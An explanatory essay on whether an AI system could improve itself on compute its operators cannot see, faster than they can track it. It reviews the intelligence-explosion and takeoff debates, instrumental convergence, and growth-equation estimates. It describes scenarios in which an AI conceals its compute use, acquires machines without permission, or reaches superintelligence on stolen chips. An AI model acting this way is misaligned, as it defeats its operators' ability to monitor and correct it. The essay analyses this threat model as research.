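# Could an AI system improve itself on hidden computing power faster than its operators can track?

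## What is the scenario, and what must be true for it to happen?

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have long discussed the possibility that AI systems will take over the work of improving AI, and that progress will then be faster than people can follow. In one version of this worry, an AI system able to do AI research starts running on computers that the company responsible for it doesn't know about, or thinks are doing something else. The system uses them to develop better versions of itself, and progress speeds up because each version is better at this work than the last. The company still judges the system by the version it knows, so its assessment becomes more and more out of date.

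The operator in this scenario is the organisation that runs an AI system and is responsible for it, and is usually also the developer. A job left running on machines that nobody checked would be enough to start the scenario, even without a dramatic escape.

### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good (1962) imagined people teaching a machine about its own construction and then asking it to design a larger and cheaper one, after which he expected an "explosive development in science". The version that people still quote is from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which described a machine that far outdoes any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one. Good argued that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last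 invention that man need ever make". Quotations often omit his condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned the reasoning into premises and a conclusion. Slightly simplified, it goes like this:

1. People will build AI of about human level.
2. Soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
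3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will soon be AI far beyond that.
4. So there will be AI far beyond the human level, perhaps as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse.

The argument depends most on the third premise. A machine better than people at designing machines can design a better machine than people can. People designed the first such machine, so it can design something better than itself, and the same holds for its successor. Because a machine that can design a better one might not do so, Chalmers qualifies every premise with "absent defeaters". Defeaters are whatever keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as disasters, lack of inclination or active prevention. By "soon" he means within decades for each step, though he thinks years would not be unreasonable.

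Hiding the self-improvement loop removes one obstacle and adds another. Operators cannot actively prevent a loop they do not know about, but the system can use only computers that nobody notices, and a shortage of resources can stop even a capable designer.

### Compute, self-improvement and tracking

Good's argument is about designs, but a design for an AI system does nothing until it runs on chips. *Compute* is computing power for AI, meaning both the chips and the number of calculations they perform. A system that improves itself needs three kinds. It needs inference compute, which runs a finished model, to do the research. It needs experiment compute to test which ideas work, and training compute to build those ideas into a new model. *Hidden compute* is compute whose use the operator does not see, or sees but does not attribute to the system using it. A *pocket* is one separate stock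 of hidden compute, such as part of a cluster or a group of rented machines.

*Recursive self-improvement* is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Some writers use the term only for the end point of this loop. In *When AI builds itself*, an account of its AI-assisted work, the leading AI developer Anthropic uses it to mean a system that designs and develops its own successor without human involvement. "We are not there yet", the company wrote in June 2026, adding that getting there depends on having enough compute. The looser sense is more useful here because the loop can begin to speed up while humans are still involved.

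*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an *intelligence explosion* as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, describes three feedback loops that could be involved, in which AI systems improve software (algorithms, data and training methods), chip design or chip manufacturing. New chip factories take years to build, and nobody could build one unnoticed. Better chip designs don't help until a factory has made the chips. An explosion on hidden computing power can therefore only be a *software intelligence explosion*, which runs on better algorithms, data and code without more chips. Arguments for an explosion that draws on all three loops don't show that one could happen on a fixed set of machines.

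*Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and its speed is measured by how long this takes. *Tracking* means knowing what a system can do, how fast that is changing and what compute it uses, soon enough to act on the knowledge. The *detection delay* is the time between a change in a system's abilities or behaviour and the operator's understanding of it.

### Three meanings of "hidden"

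Writers use "hidden" for situations that have little in common except that somebody is in the dark:

- The AI system conceals its use of compute from the operator. This requires a system that acts so as to keep people from noticing, whatever goes on inside it.
- The operator overlooks the use, although nobody meant to hide anything. Records may be out of date, for instance, or the work may run under the name of another project.
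- The operator knows what is happening and conceals it from the public. Chan and colleagues point out that AI companies use new systems internally first, so that a large part of AI research could pass to machines without outsiders seeing it.

The scenario depends on the operator lacking a true picture of what the system is doing, either because the system conceals it or because the operator simply overlooks it. Company secrecy does not hide anything from the operator, but it reduces the number of other people who might notice what the operator has missed.

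### Five conditions

The scenario happens only if all of the following are true:

1. Compute exists out of the operator's sight, or under a label that misleads the operator.
2. A capable AI system comes to run on it.
3. The amount is enough for the system to improve itself.
4. The loop accelerates, with each round of improvement making the next one faster or larger.
5. The operator fails to track the process for long enough to matter.

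The scenario does not occur if only the earlier conditions on the list hold. If a capable system runs on hidden compute but has too little of it to improve itself, the operator has a security or accounting problem, possibly a serious one, but the system's abilities stay the same. If the system does improve but the self-improvement loop fades, the operator's knowledge of its abilities is out of date by some fixed amount, and the operator can catch up. Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could make a loop fade: good ideas get harder to find, experiments need compute, some tasks resist automation, and some processes, such as long training runs, take time. All four apply to a system running on hidden compute, especially the need for compute.

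What counts as "long enough" depends on the *generation time*, the time one round of the loop takes. Forethought estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months, and notes that smaller improvements to an existing model take much less time. An operator who needs a month to notice a change falls four versions behind if each round takes a week, but less than one version behind if each round takes three months.

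### Would an AI system go looking for compute?

A capable system could end up running on hidden compute because people left a job running or filed it under the wrong heading, which requires no motive on the system's part. The system could also acquire the compute through its own actions. The standard explanation for why it would do so is that almost any goal gives it a reason to.

In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro observes that most goals take physical and computational resources to achieve, and that more resources usually allow a better result. His example is a robot built to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. It needs compute to run its algorithms, money would pay for chess books and tutors, and a more efficient search algorithm would make better use of its chips. Gaining compute and improving itself are not part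 of the robot's stated goal, but a fully rational planner with that goal would pursue both. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" and expects them to operate unless something explicitly contradicts them. In an earlier talk, *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he said that trying to keep such systems from improving themselves was hopeless, and thought the effort would be better spent on making sure they behave well as they do so.

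In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. According to the thesis, some things, including resources and cognitive enhancement, would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. A modest goal does not necessarily limit how many resources an agent would seek. An agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could use any spare resources to keep checking that there really are 32.

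By Bostrom's own account, the paperclip agent keeps acquiring resources only while doing so has no significant downside. Agents that can't easily acquire resources, or that have competitors of similar power, may find the effort not worth making. The thesis is strongest for a superintelligence without serious opposition. It is weaker for the system in the hidden-compute scenario, which starts out at about the level of a good researcher, inside an organisation that could switch it off.

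The main objection is that an agent may not pursue a resource even when it would be useful. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that Bostrom's thesis wrongly moves from the claim that resources are useful to the claim that agents will pursue them. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, adds that pursuing resources can itself interfere with a goal. A machine whose only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible would do worse if it stopped to hoard resources. Gallow also examined the thesis formally, by drawing an agent's desires at random and asking which choices those desires would make rational. He found no better than even odds that the agent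 would choose to acquire resources, although he found a bias towards choices that leave more choices open later.

The objection is weaker against this scenario than against Thorstad's main target, the claim that AI systems would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. Using some idle machines without permission is more like bending a rule than robbing a bank, and Thorstad grants that people sometimes bend their scruples. Random desires may also be a poor model of a trained system's goals. A system assigned to do AI research has an obvious use for more compute, even if it has no exotic goals. However, training can also teach a system to respect limits, and Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments don't show that it will fail to do so.

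Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position. He finds "at least an element of truth" in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but shows that one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. The idea therefore predicts little, except for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and a system on a few unnoticed machines is far from having such a chance. The argument gives operators a reason to guard against resource-seeking, but no estimate of how often to expect it. The record of what AI agents have done without permission, which had begun to form by 2026, is better evidence of that frequency.

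### Why five guesses do not simply multiply

A scenario that requires several conditions can't be more likely than the least likely of them. It is usually much less likely, because it fails if any one condition fails. Five conditions that each look fairly plausible can be improbable together.

We can multiply separate probability estimates for the five conditions only if the conditions are independent. This means that learning that one holds doesn't change the probability of the others. Otherwise, we need to estimate each condition's probability assuming the earlier ones hold. As Thorstad notes, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith does this in his six-step argument that AI could disempower humanity.

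An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose one operator in five is careless and the rest are careful. Each condition except acceleration has an 80% chance of holding with a careless operator and a 10% chance with a careful one. Whether the loop accelerates depends on the technology, so that condition has a 50% chance either way. Someone who doesn't know which kind of operator is involved would give each of the other four conditions a 24% chance (a fifth of 80% plus four fifths of 10%).

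| Condition (all figures invented) | Probability taken alone | Probability if the conditions above it hold |
|---|---|---|
| Compute exists out of sight | 24% | 24% |
| A capable system runs on it | 24% | 57% |
| The amount is enough | 24% | 76% |
| The loop accelerates | 50% | 50% |
| It stays untracked long enough | 24% | 79% |
| All five, by multiplication | 0.17% | 4.1% |

The figures in the right-hand column rise because each sign of carelessness makes another lapse more likely. Multiplying the separate guesses ignores this dependence and gives about 1 chance in 600, while accounting for it under the same assumptions gives about 1 in 24. All the conditions together are still much less likely than any one of them alone.

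One condition can also make another less likely. A pool of compute large enough for self-improvement is less likely to stay hidden than a small one, so treating size and secrecy as independent would overstate the chance of having both. An operator also has more chances to notice a loop that takes years to pull ahead than one that takes weeks, and whether a takeoff would be sudden or gradual is an old dispute.

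## Would a takeoff be sudden and local, or gradual and widespread?

A system on hidden compute can get far ahead of its operator only if one small system can improve much faster than the world around it. Writers on AI have argued about this since at least 2008. They disagree about whether a takeoff would last days or decades, and whether it would be local, with one project pulling far ahead, or widespread, with thousands of firms speeding up together. Locality matters at least as much as speed here. An operator might struggle to keep up with a fast but widespread takeoff, but no hidden system would be far ahead of the systems the operator can examine.

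### Yudkowsky's case for a sudden, local takeoff

In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this question in a long series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In the debate, "foom" means very rapid self-improvement by an AI.

Yudkowsky argues that past growth curves are a poor guide to an AI that understands its own design and can rewrite it. Natural selection produced ever more elaborate organisms, but apart from a few exceptions, such as sex, the organisms did not change how natural selection works. People accumulated science and technology, and each discovery led to others, but the human brain stayed the same. Progress still accelerated. In Yudkowsky's view, an AI that rewrote its own design would change the part that had stayed fixed, because the improved design would carry out the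 next round of improvement.

In Yudkowsky's account, an AI must reach a threshold of ability before each improvement helps it make the next. A weaker AI that tries to rewrite itself makes no progress, like a chimpanzee told to redesign its own brain. One objection is that each further step in intelligence might take exponentially more work than the last. Yudkowsky answers that natural selection put roughly constant pressure on human ancestors and doesn't seem to have needed exponentially more time for each step.

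He developed the argument in a 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, about the return a system gets from using its intelligence to become more intelligent. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written discussion with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, he describes the method as working out the lowest returns that historical observations allow. He relies most on the observation that a few genetic changes separate an ape from an animal that can build nuclear power plants. This is good evidence that small changes in design can have large effects, but weaker evidence about how easily an AI would find such changes, since evolution had millions of years to do so.

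Fast self-improvement would not by itself make a takeoff local, because other projects could copy the improvements. Yudkowsky thought copying would be hard because AI projects in 2008 used incompatible designs. Someone starting a new program could obtain data, but not ready-made knowledge from inside another program. He expected the gains to stay where they arose and build on each other, since a system could change its own code far more easily than it could sell the change to a system with a different design. He also thought people could not count on a warning, and compared a takeoff to a nuclear chain reaction, in which a tiny excess over the critical level can double the output in a tenth of a second.

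This position is the most favourable in the debate to the hidden-compute scenario. If AI systems gain little from exchanging improvements, a system loses little by hiding from the others.

### Hanson's reply: many small improvements

Hanson asks readers to imagine a company called UberTool pitching to an investor. The company has found a set of tools useful for improving each other, and it plans to keep the improved versions to itself until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would convince the investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working, and why a small AI project with the same plan should be more believable.

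The closest real case Hanson knows of is the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. Engelbart saw by 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team with that aim for years. In 1968 the team gave the first public demonstration of a computer mouse, and also showed hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson thinks this is because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small insights usually come from a large community of builders and users.

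In a conversation that Open Philanthropy (2016) summarised, Robin Hanson said that the brain appears to consist of many modules and that a single mental task may use many of them. The more modules there are, the less a system gains from an improvement to any one. He finds it implausible that a small team with tiny resources would find one big innovation in AI architecture and quickly pull away. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes this passage from Hanson's book *The Age of Em* in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he would like to see examples of single innovations that made a big difference to performance.

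Hanson also argues that Yudkowsky's account doesn't fit history. If it were right, he says, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did, but the three changes look similar in size. Yudkowsky replied that the matter was more complicated and that he had not tried to derive such predictions. More generally, Hanson argues that a system able to change its own design may still lack the wisdom to improve it.

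Hanson still expects change to be fast. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a passage in which he expects a transition lasting roughly a decade, some time in the next few centuries, after which the world economy might double every few months instead of every fifteen years as it does now. But he expects many firms to take part, since information leaks between competitors and keeps the best from getting too far ahead.

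A system on hidden compute could benefit from some of these leaks by reading published research and using public code, but it could not easily draw on a community of users who find its faults. In *What are reasonable AI fears*, Hanson (2023) puts the probability of a local explosion that ends badly at much less than one percent. He argues that sudden advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that stay secret for long are each rare, and that a technology with all three features is rarer still. He adds that owners who heavily test and monitor a profitable AI would probably notice a radical change in it. The last argument is weaker here, because operators can't test a copy they don't know is running.

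The AI systems of 2025 and 2026 don't neatly match either side's expectations. Yudkowsky thought Hanson expected a varied population of AIs, each at human level only in its own specialty, though he warned that he might be misrepresenting Hanson. But the leading systems are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, and a single model handles a very wide range of tasks. Knowledge also moves between AI systems more easily than Yudkowsky expected, because developers can train one model on the output of another.

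Yudkowsky also listed developments that his analysis ruled out. In one, programmers push an AI that hardly modifies itself to about human level, then to the level of a very smart human, then slightly beyond, and its intelligence keeps rising smoothly. Language models have come some way along this path, though very unevenly. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay arguing that self-improvement is real but will not lead to a fast takeoff, counts two or perhaps three companies with the best models and the resources to build the next ones. This is more concentrated than Hanson's broad economy, but the companies are far larger than a small team with one big idea. We cannot tell from this what will happen once AI systems do nearly all the research themselves.

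### Effort and difficulty

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied the usual vocabulary for takeoff speed. As AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, summarises it, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days. Bostrom also expressed the speed as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

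Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it. If effort and difficulty both double, progress continues at the same rate. Progress speeds up if effort grows faster than difficulty, and researchers estimate the returns to research effort (*r*) to find out whether it does.

The ratio helps show the disadvantage a hidden system would face. An AI company's open project uses the company's staff, AI systems and most of its chips, while a hidden system has only itself and a small amount of hidden compute. If, to take an invented figure, the open project applies a thousand times as much effort and both face the same difficulty, the hidden system improves at a thousandth of the speed. Discoveries that make AI easier to improve would help the open project too, if its researchers also found them.

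A hidden system could overtake its operator's best openly used system in two main ways. It could find an important idea that everyone else had missed, or the operator could hold back its own project, for instance for safety reasons. The operator could also lose track of a hidden system that never takes the lead, but it could then use its own, more advanced systems to get at least a rough idea of what the hidden one could do.

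A slower takeoff would also give the operator more chances to notice the extra use of compute through bills, inventories and security reviews. A takeoff that lasted only hours might be over before the next of these checks.

### Would a weaker version come first?

Bostrom's categories depend on how long a takeoff lasts. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) instead defines a slow takeoff by the order of events. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, output would double over eight years before it doubled over two.

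Christiano's slow takeoff is very fast by ordinary standards. An economy that doubles in fifteen years grows by just under 5% a year, and one that doubles in four years grows by about 19%. The definition only requires that the world economy double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

In a passage-by-passage discussion of his reasoning with Yudkowsky, Christiano argues that people will probably build a slightly worse AI before they build an incredibly intelligent one. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world, producing almost as much economic growth and military capability as the more intelligent one. The most powerful systems would then appear in a world that was already changing dramatically, and people would have noticed the change.

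Yudkowsky accepts that there will be precursors but denies that their effects must be nearly as large as those of what follows. The first nuclear reactor was almost self-sustaining an hour before it became self-sustaining, but that had no practical importance. Chimpanzees have nearly all the brain machinery that humans have but far less than a tenth of the impact. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, added little new technology but broke the trend in how well computers played.

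Christiano had anticipated the chimpanzee example. He argued that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas people who build AI will aim for usefulness at every stage, so AI's usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky thinks this gives a reason why AI might differ from evolution but does not show that AI will avoid a similar jump.

One of Yudkowsky's counterexamples resembles the hidden-compute scenario. In it, an AI that helps build other AIs becomes general enough to conceal its abilities, and a hidden version of it reaches superintelligence on stolen chips. He stresses that this is only one possible path and that his view does not depend on it. A possible example is enough to show, as he intends, that a gradual lead-up does not guarantee a gradual outcome.

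World output may also give poor warning of a takeoff. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and the rest. If the AI part starts small, it can accelerate for a long time before total growth changes much. AI could then develop gradually and still fail Christiano's test.

So far the order of events has favoured Christiano's view. AI systems that assist researchers came into wide use before any that could replace them, which gives operators time to learn what such systems do and to prepare for more capable ones. But operators can be warned about a kind of system and still not know where every copy of it is running. A hidden system could also start as one of the weaker versions and improve from there.

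### Spare chips and a missing idea

Small amounts of compute could matter much more if AI research is limited by ideas rather than chips. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg discussed this possibility in a 2010 paper, *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity*. If the software for human-level AI arrives late, chips will already be cheap and plentiful, and people could run a great many copies of it almost at once. This surplus is called *hardware overhang*. As a hypothetical example, if a new method needs a thousandth of the compute, 100 unnoticed chips can suddenly do the work of 100,000.

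The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes an extreme version of this argument. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), subtitled "Brain in a box in a basement", he predicts that language models will never become superintelligent but that a different kind of AI will. He cites the human brain as evidence that such an AI is possible. Humans learned farming, science and rocketry with the same brain design, which is simple enough for a small genome to specify. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has yet worked out how to build.

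His numbers are far from the usual ones:

- **Compute:** A single graphics card of the kind sold for video games would be enough for an AI with human ability and speed, and even for training it from scratch.
- **Research:** It would take 0 to 30 person-years to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence. Byrnes contrasts this with the scenario *AI 2027*, which has millions of person-years for the same step.
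- **Time:** The step would take two years at most, and might happen within a single training run.

He thinks the last stretch is so short because this kind of AI would not get a head start by imitating human text. It would have to do most of the hard work before it could do anything language models can't, and very little would then remain. Its developers might still be testing it when it became superintelligent, so the public would probably not see an earlier release.

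In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, a commenter whom others call Ryan says he thinks early versions of the new method would need perhaps a thousand times the compute of the final one. People with big clusters would use these versions anyway, combined with language models. He therefore expects someone to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before a gaming card is enough for superintelligence. As a rough comparison, he estimates that an AlphaZero-type Go program, which learns by playing against itself, needs 30 to 300 times more compute to get from skilled human play to far beyond the best humans.

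Another commenter adds that evolution builds brains in small steps that are each useful, so partial versions should be useful too. Others aren't convinced, since someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may find that nothing works until the last piece is in place, even though engineers developed the engine gradually. Byrnes accepts that early versions would work badly, and claims that they would look unimpressive until shortly before the end.

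If Byrnes is right, enough hidden compute would be easy to find. He thinks tens of thousands of groups could train such an AI, and that knowing where all the giant data centres are would help governments only slightly. But his scenario differs from a hidden self-improvement loop. The takeoff would be sharp even if the AI did nothing to improve itself, because so little work would remain. It might also happen on a machine that its developers knew all about, without their realising how close they were to a takeoff.

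The expensive systems of 2025 and 2026 show how much compute the known methods use, and a hidden copy of a language model would depend on those methods until it found better ones. These systems can't disprove a prediction about a kind of AI that nobody has built, but they are relevant to Byrnes's expectation that language models would remain research aids comparable to a search engine. According to *Lossy self-improvement*, AI tools are abruptly transforming engineering and research jobs, which makes it riskier to assume that existing methods will stop well short of independent research.

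### Can an isolated system learn enough?

Even with enough chips and good ideas, a system might lack experience. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automated AI research will not quickly produce an AI that is superhuman at everything, because nobody gets good at most things without practice. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed writes that an isolated AI that improved itself against its own tests would seem to approach superintelligence, but much of the gain would disappear outside the data centre.

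Reed's argument depends on what kind of records exist. The internet contains the code that programmers write, but for most other tasks it contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to learning chess from commentary instead of games. A more efficient learner would not help if the relevant data did not exist.

Reed thinks simulations would not fill the gap either, because a system can't tell whether it is getting better at a task it doesn't understand, and some information doesn't exist until customers, voters or opponents react. He thinks this also applies to a system that tries to perfect its ability to learn on the job, since it would need a wide range of real problems to find out which learning method works best.

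Reed cites the way companies were training models in 2026 as support. One supplier of training tasks describes an engineer spending a week on each task to fix a single observed failure. Reed takes this as a sign that skills still don't transfer well between areas, though he concedes he may be mischaracterising the method. Tests can mislead even in programming. He says the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known test of software repair.

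This objection limits the breadth of a hidden system's abilities more than its capacity to keep improving itself. To keep improving, the system mainly needs to get better at AI research, which consists largely of programming and running experiments on computers. Reed thinks practice material is most plentiful in those areas. An operator could therefore lose track of a system that had become excellent at AI research but was still poor at running a business. The system could seek wider experience through the internet, but each customer or correspondent might notice it.

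### What AI researchers expected in 2025

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofit organisations. The team invited 182 people and did not choose them at random, so the interviews show the range of opinion among people willing to discuss the subject, but not how common each opinion is in the field.

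Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively. But sixteen interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Compute came up as a possible limit in eleven interviews, and data in five. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. People at the companies may know more about recent progress, but they may also have joined because they already believed in it, as some of them pointed out.

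According to the study's abstract, 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding or research systems for internal use. The results section gives a lower figure for a similar question. Of the 20 researchers who answered clearly, ten expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the circumstances.

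Internal use would hide the models only from outsiders, but the researchers' concern about the pace of change applies to operators too. In 17 interviews, they worried that AI development would move faster than people's ability to understand or control it. But most did not expect this to begin with a sudden jump. Seventeen researchers described AI systems that first help with programming, then work more independently, and eventually make discoveries of their own.

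## When does self-improvement speed up, and when does it fade?

An AI system that improves itself raises both the effort and the difficulty in Bostrom's ratio, because it becomes a better researcher but also uses up the improvements that are easiest to find. Economists have studied the same balance for technology in general, and researchers have applied the economists' equations to AI.

### The growth equation

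Chan and colleagues describe AI research with two quantities. Software quality, *A*, stands for how good the algorithms, data and code are. Research effort, *E*, is the amount of work that researchers do, whether they are people or AI systems. The speed of progress is then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left-hand side is the rate at which software quality rises. The two exponents on the right describe how research responds to effort and to past success:

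- **λ (lambda)** says how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.
- **β (beta)** says how quickly ideas get harder to find. If effort stays the same, each doubling of *A* takes 2^β times as long as the one before. With a β of 1, that is twice as long.

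The economist Charles Jones introduced this kind of equation in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. In an economy, the number of researchers depends mostly on population, so better technology does little to increase research effort directly. If AI systems do all the research, better software can increase it directly. Suppose the number of chips is fixed and a software improvement halves the compute needed to run one AI researcher. The same chips can then run twice as many, so *E* grows in proportion to *A*.

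Better software can also make each AI researcher more capable instead of reducing the computing power it needs. Chan and colleagues keep *E* proportional to *A* in this case too, so they treat a gain in capability as if it added researchers. They call this assumption potentially questionable.

Each time *A* doubles, the remaining ideas are harder to find, so at the old level of effort the next doubling would take 2^β times as long. But there are also twice as many AI researchers, who together work 2^λ times as fast. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. If λ is larger than β, the doublings get shorter and progress accelerates, and if λ is smaller, they get longer and progress fades.

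Researchers usually express this as the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1 and fades when it is below 1. When *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential, so every doubling takes the same time. *r* does not depend on the number of chips. In this simple model, a system with few chips starts more slowly than one with many, but its progress accelerates under the same condition, unless the shortage of compute holds up the research.

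### An accelerating case and a fading case

For their worked example, Chan and colleagues average estimates from three fields of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.39. After each doubling, new ideas are harder to find, which would make the next doubling take 2.01 times as long, but the larger workforce is 2.64 times as fast, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. The first takes 4.5 months, roughly the time in which software improvements alone have recently doubled the efficiency of AI training.

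With invented values of λ = 0.7 and β = 1.0, by contrast, the harder ideas double the time needed, but the larger workforce is only 1.62 times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes about 23% longer than the last.

| Doubling of software quality | Accelerating case: length in months | Accelerating case: total so far | Fading case (invented): length in months | Fading case (invented): total so far |
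|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Third | 2.6 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 16.9 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 14.1 | 10.3 | 35.6 |
| Seventh | 0.9 | 16.1 | 15.7 | 64 |
| Ninth | 0.5 | 17.3 | 23.8 | 107 |

In both cases, nine doublings make the software 512 times as good. In the accelerating case they take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. At ten times the starting speed, a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. In the fading case the ninth doubling alone takes about 24 months, and all nine take almost nine years. Even an operator who had missed the loop for years would have more and more time to catch up.

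A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, even though some of them will duplicate each other's work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives 1 as the upper limit for λ in Jones's model. Changing λ while keeping the ratio of λ to β fixed doesn't affect the threshold, but it does affect the pace, which depends on the difference between λ and β. If we keep *r* at 1.39 and lower λ to 1, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 23 months instead of 17.

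### How well do researchers know *r*?

The values in the accelerating case come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), a study for the research group Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill estimated how much software had improved for a given amount of research in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field, and software quality by existing estimates of how quickly better algorithms had reduced the compute needed for a given performance. They then fitted the growth equation to these figures.

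Their central estimate of *r* is 1.26 for computer vision (90% interval 0.73 to 2.09) and 1.89 for language models (1.07 to 3.21). For reinforcement learning, the 90% interval is 0.38 to 2.71. These intervals are wide, and only the one for language models lies entirely above 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares these with other published estimates, including 0.83 for computer chess.

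The intervals cover statistical uncertainty but not all the weaknesses of the data. The number of papers in a field is a poor measure of research effort because ideas move between fields. The Transformer, the design behind modern language models, uses a type of connection inspired by work in computer vision, which a count of language papers leaves out. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of improvement for software, so they had to assume the rate was steady.

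Their second method uses the growth of staff and compute at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, between 2022 and 2025, and gives an *r* of about 0.96. This figure isn't adjusted for compute staying fixed. On one simple assumption, that adjustment would cut all their estimates to a third of their value, putting them all below 1. But the second method also leaves out research done outside OpenAI, which the company often draws on. If research effort grew more slowly outside the company than inside it, the true *r* is higher.

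The rapid growth of compute may have pushed the estimates up. The usual method counts any progress that compute can't explain as software progress, but some software improvements only help when compute grows as well. The Transformer, for example, gives large gains at high levels of training compute and relatively small ones at low levels. Tadepalli reports a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, which leaves a factor of about 2.6 for everything else.

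This affects a hidden loop more than an open one, because a system confined to the machines it already has can't keep benefiting from methods that work best at ever larger scale, the way a company that keeps buying chips can. An *r* estimated from the past decade is therefore probably too high for a hidden loop.

*r* could also be higher than the estimates. Chan and colleagues note that most estimates ignore improvements that come after a model's main training, such as better use of tools. Making researchers more capable may also help more than adding researchers, since even a huge group of mediocre ones may not be able to replace one genius.

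More fundamentally, economists have tested the equation on economies that grow by a few percent a year. The equation sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it predicts almost instant progress if the workforce is large enough. Ho and Whitfill point out that even an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish. And *r* can't stay above 1 forever, because computing has physical limits. The evidence makes an accelerating loop plausible, but it is too weak to rule out a fading one, especially on a fixed set of machines.

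### How long does one round take?

In the accelerating case, each doubling takes less time than the one before. All the doublings together, including the infinitely many after the ninth, take only about 19 months, at which point the equation gives infinite software quality (a vertical asymptote on a graph). Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen in reality. Something must make the equation fail before then, and he thinks the generation time is one likely cause.

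The equation assumes that every small improvement immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, developers must train and test an improved system before it can do research. Ord compares this to the feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone. Those steps are too short to notice, but a round of AI development can take months.

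Ord proves that growth in rounds reaches infinity at a finite date only if the rounds shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a limited time, and the improvements add up to more than any fixed limit. For example, rounds of one month, half a month, a quarter of a month and so on all finish within two months, so adding the same amount in each round is enough to reach infinity. But if the rounds take one month, half a month, a third of a month and so on, their total time has no limit. Growth then can't reach infinity at a finite date, however fast the improvements grow, as long as each one is finite. Any minimum length for a round also rules it out.

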